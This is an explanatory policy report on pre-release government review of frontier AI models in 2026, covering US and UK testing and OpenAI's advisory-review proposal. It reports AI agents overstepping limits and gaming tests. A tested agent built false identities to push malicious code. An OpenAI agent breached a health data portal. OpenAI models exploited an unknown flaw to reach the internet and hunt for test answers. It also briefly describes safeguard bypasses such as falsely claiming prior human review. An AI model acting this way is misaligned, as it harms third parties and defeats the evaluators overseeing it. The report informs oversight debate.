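# Mandatory regulator review or public comment before releasing frontier AI models

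## What review before release is and how its designs differ

Pre-release review is an examination of an AI model by a body outside the company that built it, finished or due before release. Governments, legislators and AI companies disagree about whether the law should require it, whether a reviewer should be able to stop a release, and whether the public should have a say. As of December 2026, neither the US nor the British government requires a pre-release review, but both test new models by agreement with the companies.

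The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a trip. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate such models and assume systems built for a single job. General-purpose models are harder to review because nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with them, and what a model can do depends partly on the instructions and tools people give it.

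Legislators need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". They usually set a threshold based on training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the model), the size of the developer, or measured capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international body, uses capability alone and also includes agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Under a capability threshold, someone has to test a model to learn whether the review covers it.

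Release means making a model available to people outside the company, whether through a product, through an interface for programmers, or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In a gated release, the company first gives access to a limited set of approved users, so a review scheme has to specify whether review must come before that step or only before the general launch.

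### What a reviewer does

What a reviewer can find out depends on access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer would. Gray-box access opens some of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them. "Outside-the-box" access extends to source code, training data and the company's own test results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion, and rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Shallow access makes a test more likely to miss a real danger, which is called a false negative. Deeper access could let outsiders leak trade secrets, and supporting them takes up staff time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose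 models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

Capability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples of the risks US government evaluators should focus on. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators often want a version without its usual safeguards, and US developers frequently supply one, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

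British evaluators ran tests of this sort on July 25-28, 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created false online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. Ordinary customers get the model with its filters on, so the results are a poor guide to everyday use. They do suggest what could happen if the filters failed, and that the tests themselves need to be contained.

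Agents take more work to test than chatbots. Older methods checked only the end result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, argues in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that an evaluator who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake.

In red teaming, evaluators test a model's safeguards by trying to get round them. In earlier work with Anthropic, US government evaluators got past safety mechanisms by claiming that human review had already happened and by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

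At the end of the review, the evaluators send a report to the developer and sometimes to others. The developer may fix the problems they found, and may describe the evaluation in the system card, which companies publish with a new model to document its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

### The two government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, by October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because an executive order had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI signed its first testing agreements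 in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released to the public. It has a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent head and, according to SecureWorld, no permanent legal standing.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023, has about eight times CAISI's budget. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But it lacks legal power. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". According to the committee, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure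 of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

Testing by agreement depends on the goodwill of the developer and, evidently, of the developer's home government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's explanation, reported in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that only a set of US organizations had the model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026)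 notes that access returned after 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take it for granted.

A British law would not remove the second dependency, because most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British courts. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain.

### Five choices that define a scheme

Review is mandatory when the law requires the developer to undergo it. It is binding when its result decides whether the developer may lawfully release the model, and advisory when the developer may reject the findings. Whether review is mandatory is a separate choice from whether it is binding, though people often treat any compulsory review as a license. A legislature can require all frontier developers to submit their models and still let them release against the reviewer's advice. A developer could also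 join a scheme voluntarily and agree by contract to wait for clearance. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of gaps in British safeguards has separate entries for the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

Comply or explain falls between purely advisory and binding review. It requires a developer either to follow a recommendation or to publish its reasons for not following it. This works only if outsiders learn what the recommendation was, so it matters who sees the findings. A reviewer may report to the developer alone, to other parts of government, or to the public, perhaps with sensitive passages removed. Disclosure can also change without a change in the law. CAISI used to publish reports on how particular systems performed but stopped, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, the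 Associated Press reported.

Public comment is a fixed period in which anyone may submit views on a published proposal before the decision. It requires more openness than publishing a report afterwards, because the developer or the reviewer must publish something while the release is still undecided.

The remaining design choice is the deadline default, which determines whether a model may ship or must wait if the reviewer has not finished in time. If the model may ship, a slow or understaffed reviewer loses its chance to influence the release. If it must wait, the developer bears the delay, and even an advisory review can hold up a product until the review ends, although its result is not binding.

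The table below compares three schemes on these choices. The first is the voluntary US framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Its entries follow the order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), because the White House had still not published the finished framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The second is the UK AISI's testing by agreement. The third is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to retain an outside auditor every year, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

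| | US framework | UK AISI testing | Illinois yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the result decide whether a model may be released? | No; the order authorizes no licensing | No | No |
| Who sees the findings? | Federal agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | The institute and the developer; the institute publishes some reports | At least the developer, which hires the auditor |
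| May the public comment before a release? | No provision for it | No | No |
| What if the reviewer is late? | The model may ship; agencies get up to 30 days' access before it goes to other trusted partners | The model may ship | No release waits for the audit |

Of the three schemes, only Illinois's is compulsory, and it examines a company's compliance over a year rather than any single model. A developer could therefore pass its audit and later release a model that no outsider had tested. None of the three schemes can stop a release. The British committee wants a new regulator, separate from the UK AISI, with power to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Bills in the US Congress also address whether a regulator should have this power. Some proposals give the review to an independent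 verification organization, a private auditor that the government licenses, rather than to a government agency.

### Comment on rules and comment on a release

Public comment on AI already exists, but it covers general guidance. In late 2026, NIST was inviting comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to build a weapon. Anyone may respond, and the responses may change how evaluators test models for years. No company has to delay releasing a model during the comment period.

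Public comment on a single release would work differently from comment on rules. The developer or the reviewer would publish material about one named model, such as a draft system card or the reviewer's findings, and people would respond before the company or the government decided. They would have days or weeks instead of months, and the material would include facts that the company has commercial reasons to keep private and that the government may want to keep from attackers. Experience with comment on rules is therefore weak evidence of whether comment on releases would be practical.

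### Why the moment of release matters

The importance of a review before release depends on how the model is released. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can add filters, close accounts or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days after the launch, the US government issued a directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the model. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to be sure of complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defense think tank RUSI. Withdrawing a model prevents further use but does not undo what users have already done with it.

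Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machine, remove its safeguards if they know how, and share copies. The developer can stop distributing the weights but can't recall copies already downloaded. A reviewer must therefore find a dangerous capability before release to keep it out of circulation, whereas a review of a hosted model can still be useful if it finishes a month late. The World Internet Conference report makes a similar distinction, recommending dangerous-capability tests before deployment where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. A "may ship" default is therefore much riskier for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

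Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have no testing agreement with CAISI. Government testers can still examine these models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But once the weights are public, testers can only warn users and defenders.

### Use inside the company

A review tied to release does not cover what happens earlier. Companies train a model, test it and use it for their own coding and research before releasing it to customers, and an agent with internet access can do damage at each of these stages. Even a strict review timed to a launch would not have covered two incidents involving OpenAI's models. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal and gained access to files. AFP places the incident during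 training. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cyber evaluation. The models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and were looking for the solutions to the test.

The British committee therefore wants safeguards to apply during development as well as at deployment. To check them, reviewers would need a different kind of access than they have now. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most outside evaluators have never seen a developer's live internal systems, so it is hard for them to judge whether the company's internal precautions are good enough. In the United States, the measures for the development stage are voluntary. In October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies issued ten recommended practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including confirming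 containment before an agent resumes work. Six companies that signed a safety accord with the Trump administration have also agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

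## How the United States reviewed new models in 2026

At the start of 2026, no federal rule required AI developers to show the government a new model before releasing it. The Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests on its first day in office, calling it overly burdensome, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). By the end of June 2026, the same administration had forced one company to withdraw its best models and asked another to keep its newest model from most customers. Both supporters and opponents of pre-release review cite these events in their arguments.

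### Claude Mythos and the spring agreements

The government's concern began with hacking. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company judged it too dangerous for public release. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 industry partners to strengthen their own defenses, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The company named this restricted release Project Glasswing. A small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement, as Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

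Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's new AI model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, regulators consider every bank at the meeting important to the stability of the financial system.

On April 29, an administration official said that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 companies and organizations access to Mythos. Security was one reason. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lowenkron and Anderson cite. Partly because it was a customer itself, the government was trying to influence who got access to a model before it had any process for reviewing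 one.

The formal arrangements remained voluntary. When CAISI signed its new testing agreements on May 5, it said it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part, according to NIST. CAISI presented the work as a way to inform the government and help companies improve their products, and did not announce any power to delay a release.

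### The order Trump postponed and the order he signed

The White House then tried to formalize these arrangements. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office on May 21, where President Trump was to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

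*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar. Sacks reportedly said some in the industry feared that voluntary review would become licensing. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly also opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. Days earlier, however, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

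According to a leaked draft, the industry was objecting to a plan for developers to give the government access to certain models well before release. Accounts of the timing differ. SiliconANGLE describes a review at least 90 days before release, while Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a 90-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but accepted that a company that took part would launch later than one that didn't. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff for all the models that might arrive in that period.

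Trump signed a narrower version of the executive order on June 2, without a ceremony. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had got the window shortened to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary while others in the discussions pushed to make it mandatory.

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, works in stages:

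1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
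4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The order covers models based only on their cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as the period before a public launch. It sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a developer could follow the order exactly and launch to the public much more than 30 days after first giving the government access.

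Under section 3(c), the best-known clause, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for this language. The leaked May draft already contained it, so the clause alone had not satisfied the draft's opponents.

The clause stops officials from claiming that this part of the order gives them a licensing power, but it does not ban licensing under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves any powers officials have under those laws and provides that the order creates no rights a company could enforce in court.

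According to Fortune (2026), the White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order's voluntary design but worried that the order was vague.

CAISI also stopped publishing its results in June. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo.

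### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AISI and several private organizations joined Anthropic's staff in testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. Fable 5 had therefore already undergone the kind of voluntary review the order encouraged.

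Anthropic received the directive that led it to switch off both models at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The government issued it under export controls, laws that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The letter to Anthropic gave no specifics, and the company complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested the finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could produce the same results, and that the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos.

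A senior administration official attributed the controls to Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw. But the detailed technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing the flaw was minor.

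Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It believes no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, and it warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In the same statement, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a transparent and technically grounded process.

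Negotiations took about two weeks. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Fortune (2026). On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Published counts of the suspension differ because of this one-day gap. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) gives 18 days, which runs to the lifting of the controls, while De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) gives 19, which matches the return of access.

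Anthropic changed the product and how it dealt with the government. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. Government testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when the government suspended the model. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

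The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Although the dispute concerned Fable 5, Anthropic's published commitments also cover future models. The company promised the government expanded early access to those that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with time to test both before a broad release. It also promised staff to work with government evaluators, computing power for their tests, and quick notice of significant bypasses. Some of this continued work that Anthropic was already doing.

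### The gated release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. It had previewed the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Altman spoke on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved the model". The source said the government was interested because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

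Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The company argued that the restriction kept its best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It agreed to the limit because it thought this was the surest route to a broad release within weeks.

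OpenAI had judged that Sol, the most powerful of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell below "Cyber Critical", a danger threshold in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company still saw a large step up in capability and considered a phased release sensible. It disagreed with the government mainly about how involved officials should be in choosing who got access.

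Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the customer list. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and described a procedure in which it sent names and the government gave feedback. Axios reported that the government had approved the companies, and Roytburg and Nolan wrote that customers first had to be cleared. The procedure OpenAI described could have given officials anything from a courtesy notice to a veto, and no case has become public that shows what happened when an official objected to a name.

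CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would launch all three GPT-5.6 models on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

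### The secret framework

Both episodes predated the framework that the June order called for. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft in late July and submitted edits, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). On August 3 the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. The next day, officials went through the finished document with industry staff, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

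Even the companies at the August meeting may not have a copy of the document. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Smaller companies and open-source developers had mostly been absent from the discussions.

A few of the terms have leaked:

- The framework exempts open-weight models, though officials told the August meeting that they were considering including them, as Mitchell reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).
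- It applies only to the top products of US developers, according to Politico reporting cited by Semafor.
- It includes no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July.

The first exemption, for open-weight models, is hard to defend on safety grounds. Developers can't recall weights after releasing them, so an early check is most valuable for these models. The exemption may reflect that the strongest closed models were better at hacking than open ones, but outsiders can't tell without the framework's text.

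In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration to enforce its freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, as Gold reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). On September 9, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right.

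Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework's standards, its requirements and how its process operates, but accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages for national security. The letter argued that the government could use its early access to restrict what the public gets, and that Congress could not legislate well on frontier AI without seeing the administration's own rules. It also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would help them keep their lead, a point Stan also makes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

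A Semafor columnist partly defended secrecy. He argued that the government has few real safety standards to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In his view, the framework's practical use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for both attack and defense, and a government would naturally want to keep that private.

That is a good reason to classify what the NSA finds, but a weaker one to hide who must decide, by when, and on what grounds. De Mooy notes that US export controls have separated the two for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels that triggered the rules but kept its methods of assessment classified. She proposes publishing the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review, so that developers can predict before they finish training whether a model will be subject to one. She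 also wants the government to publish its criteria for trusted partners. By her count, roughly 100 organizations had access in August, and nobody outside the process knew how the government had selected them.

The framework was still secret on October 6, when Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that Democrats were again demanding answers.

### The September commitment and outside auditors

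In the fall, the administration turned to outside audits. Leading developers made a joint safety commitment on September 29, and the White House's "SI Force" (SI stands for "super intelligence") set a December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors.

An auditor who monitors a company continuously could cover training and internal use, which a review timed to a launch misses. But the company hires the auditor, and as with the framework, companies participate by agreement rather than because a statute requires it.

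### Did voluntary review become permission in practice?

Critics from different camps describe the US review of new models as a form of licensing. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic of it, argues that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Roytburg and Nolan report both views. De Mooy suggests that companies cooperated because they expected resisting to be worse for them than complying.

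The administration is right about its own order, which does not require developers to submit anything. The timing also supports its case. The government acted only after Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, on the basis of a new report, whereas a true licensing system would have required approval before the launch. OpenAI also began working with the government on GPT-5.6 before the Fable directive, according to Axios, so fear of a similar directive can't explain all of its cooperation.

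But the White House official's statement that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" does not fit what happened in June. The directive had legal force, and Anthropic could not put Fable 5 back on sale until the Commerce Department agreed. The June order did not prevent this because it did not change export powers. OpenAI then received a request to limit its release while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order. Even without a written threat, OpenAI could see what the Commerce Department could do. It complied, so it is not known what would have happened if it had refused. In its September request about British testers, the White House again assumed that the US review came first.

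The evidence supports a limited version of the critics' claim. In June and July, Anthropic and OpenAI in practice needed the government's assent to release models widely, Anthropic because of a legal order and OpenAI because it chose not to refuse a request. Two cases a few weeks apart, both about hacking, do not establish that every frontier model now needs permission, but they do show that the government can restrict a release without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally contain. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, officials would improvise under pressure and overreach. Several bills in Congress would replace the improvised system with a statutory one.

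Better records could settle much of the disagreement. De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. If those figures showed that companies had launched models over officials' objections without consequences, they would be stronger evidence for the White House's account than any disclaimer in the order.

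## The case for review that recommends but cannot block

On June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed his voluntary order, OpenAI proposed a law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint for Congress. The law would make government testing compulsory but leave the decision to release with the company. CAISI would test for risks from hacking, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

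### How the scheme would work

OpenAI's process has six steps:

1. Congress makes CAISI a permanent body and gives it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the law requires developers to submit their most capable models before public release.
3. CAISI tests what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished product is, within a deadline set by statute.
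4. CAISI recommends mitigations, meaning changes that would reduce the risks. It neither approves nor blocks the release.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes CAISI's findings and how it responded to them.
6. If CAISI misses the deadline because it lacks staff, hardware or anything else it needs, the developer may release the model without penalty.

Here, review is mandatory, but its result is advisory and the developer may release the model by default. This comes close to "comply or explain", although OpenAI does not say that a developer must give reasons for each recommendation it rejects.

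The condition in the second step could postpone the whole scheme, since OpenAI sets no date and names nobody to decide when CAISI is ready. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, annotated the blueprint in a paper of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and expects the main costs to be experts' pay and classified computing facilities.

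OpenAI also leaves open how long the deadline should be, when the clock starts, and whether CAISI would finish a late evaluation after the release. The start matters because a developer could use up the time by giving CAISI only limited access to the model. A statute could prevent this by starting the clock only when CAISI has everything it needs.

In addition to the review, large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year, and organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess how companies use powerful models internally. Companies would remain liable for severe harms. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

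### Why leave the decision to the developer?

OpenAI's case begins with the classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that federal agencies have and no company can replicate. A government weapons specialist may be able to tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen would remove a real obstacle for an attacker when the company's own staff cannot. When CAISI found ways round Anthropic's safeguards in earlier tests, the company fixed the weaknesses without an order, so a tester doesn't always need a veto to be useful. Khan agrees that the government has these assets, but she points out that getting classified material to CAISI's testers would require clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

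The next premise is that publication gives a company more reason to heed a warning. Customers, journalists and members of Congress would learn what CAISI found and what the company did about it. If the company released the model anyway and someone was hurt, it would also struggle to convince a court that it hadn't known of the danger. Experience with older review bodies provides some evidence of how strongly companies respond to published advice.

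The blueprint weakens this premise by having the developer publish the findings, which lets the company write the public account of its own review. OpenAI would let companies redact their transparency reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, categories Khan thinks are broad enough to cover almost anything. If the same exceptions applied to CAISI's findings, readers might not learn which recommendation the company had rejected.

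OpenAI also wants to avoid a "single institutional gatekeeper". An official who can block a release could use that power to favor a competitor or punish a company for its politics. During the limited release of GPT-5.6 a few weeks later, Altman told employees that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. He wrote publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

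This premise fits poorly with the blueprint's opening pages, where OpenAI argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Under its scheme, each company would still decide when to release its own models, and could launch one the day after reading CAISI's findings. OpenAI could answer that the findings would help Congress write better rules, but Congress takes months or years to pass a law.

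OpenAI's last premise is that developers improve their models in small steps and learn from how people use each version. If every version needed review, they might save up changes for fewer, larger releases, which would be harder to assess. OpenAI therefore wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Its own versions follow one another quickly. It launched GPT-5.6 in July, and by early September the government had reviewed its successor, Astra, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Later that month OpenAI was already deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Sensible thresholds would reduce delay, but they are no reason to prefer advice to a veto, because a licensing law could exempt small updates too.

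Another argument for advisory review is that safety tests are not yet reliable enough to decide whether a model can be released. OpenAI only hints at this when it asks Congress to add to CAISI's duties gradually. According to Khan, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and even tests for hacking and weapons risks lack agreed methods. An adviser can report that a result is worrying but uncertain, while a licensing official must approve or block the model and will sometimes block a safe one or clear a dangerous one. This is a good reason to begin with advisory review, but it will weaken as the tests improve.

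### Objections from the Institute for Security and Technology

Khan doubts that a review is a gate if the reviewer cannot block a release. She describes OpenAI's version as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She accepts that publicity before a release and liability after it can work for most of what the framework covers, but she objects to relying on them for catastrophes.

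Suppose CAISI publicly warns that a model would substantially help someone spread a dangerous disease, and the developer releases it anyway. Courts could later award damages, but these would not undo an epidemic and could far exceed what the company can pay. A company that expects to go bankrupt in the worst case has less reason to prevent it than one that would have to pay in full.

OpenAI also says little about how liability would work. Khan notes that a law would have to specify how careful a developer must be, who may sue, and whether following the framework protects a company in court. If following it were a complete defense, a developer could publish CAISI's warning, release the model anyway, and be safer from lawsuits than it would have been without a review.

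Her other main objection is to the deadline. A model may ship when CAISI runs out of time, so the scheme constrains developers least when CAISI is overloaded. If three companies submit models in the same two weeks and CAISI can finish only one evaluation on time, the other two models can go on sale without completed findings. Their developers then have little to publish and no recommendations to answer, which removes the public pressure as well as the delay. The deadline could also give companies a reason to launch at busy times, or to lobby against a larger budget for CAISI.

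The order in which Congress acts also matters, because it can override state laws with one vote, while Khan expects CAISI's tests and a pool of qualified assessors to take years to develop. If Congress overrode state laws at the same time as it created the federal review, developers would escape rules already in force, such as California's SB 53, before the review could replace them.

Khan also worries about who writes the tests, because CAISI would develop its methods for measuring recursive self-improvement with the companies, using measurements they supply. In her view, a neutral law that rests on industry benchmarks would amount to an industry regime. This is a serious problem, but a veto would not solve it, because a regulator with the power to block would depend on the same tests, and companies would have even more reason to influence them.

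### Replies and repairs

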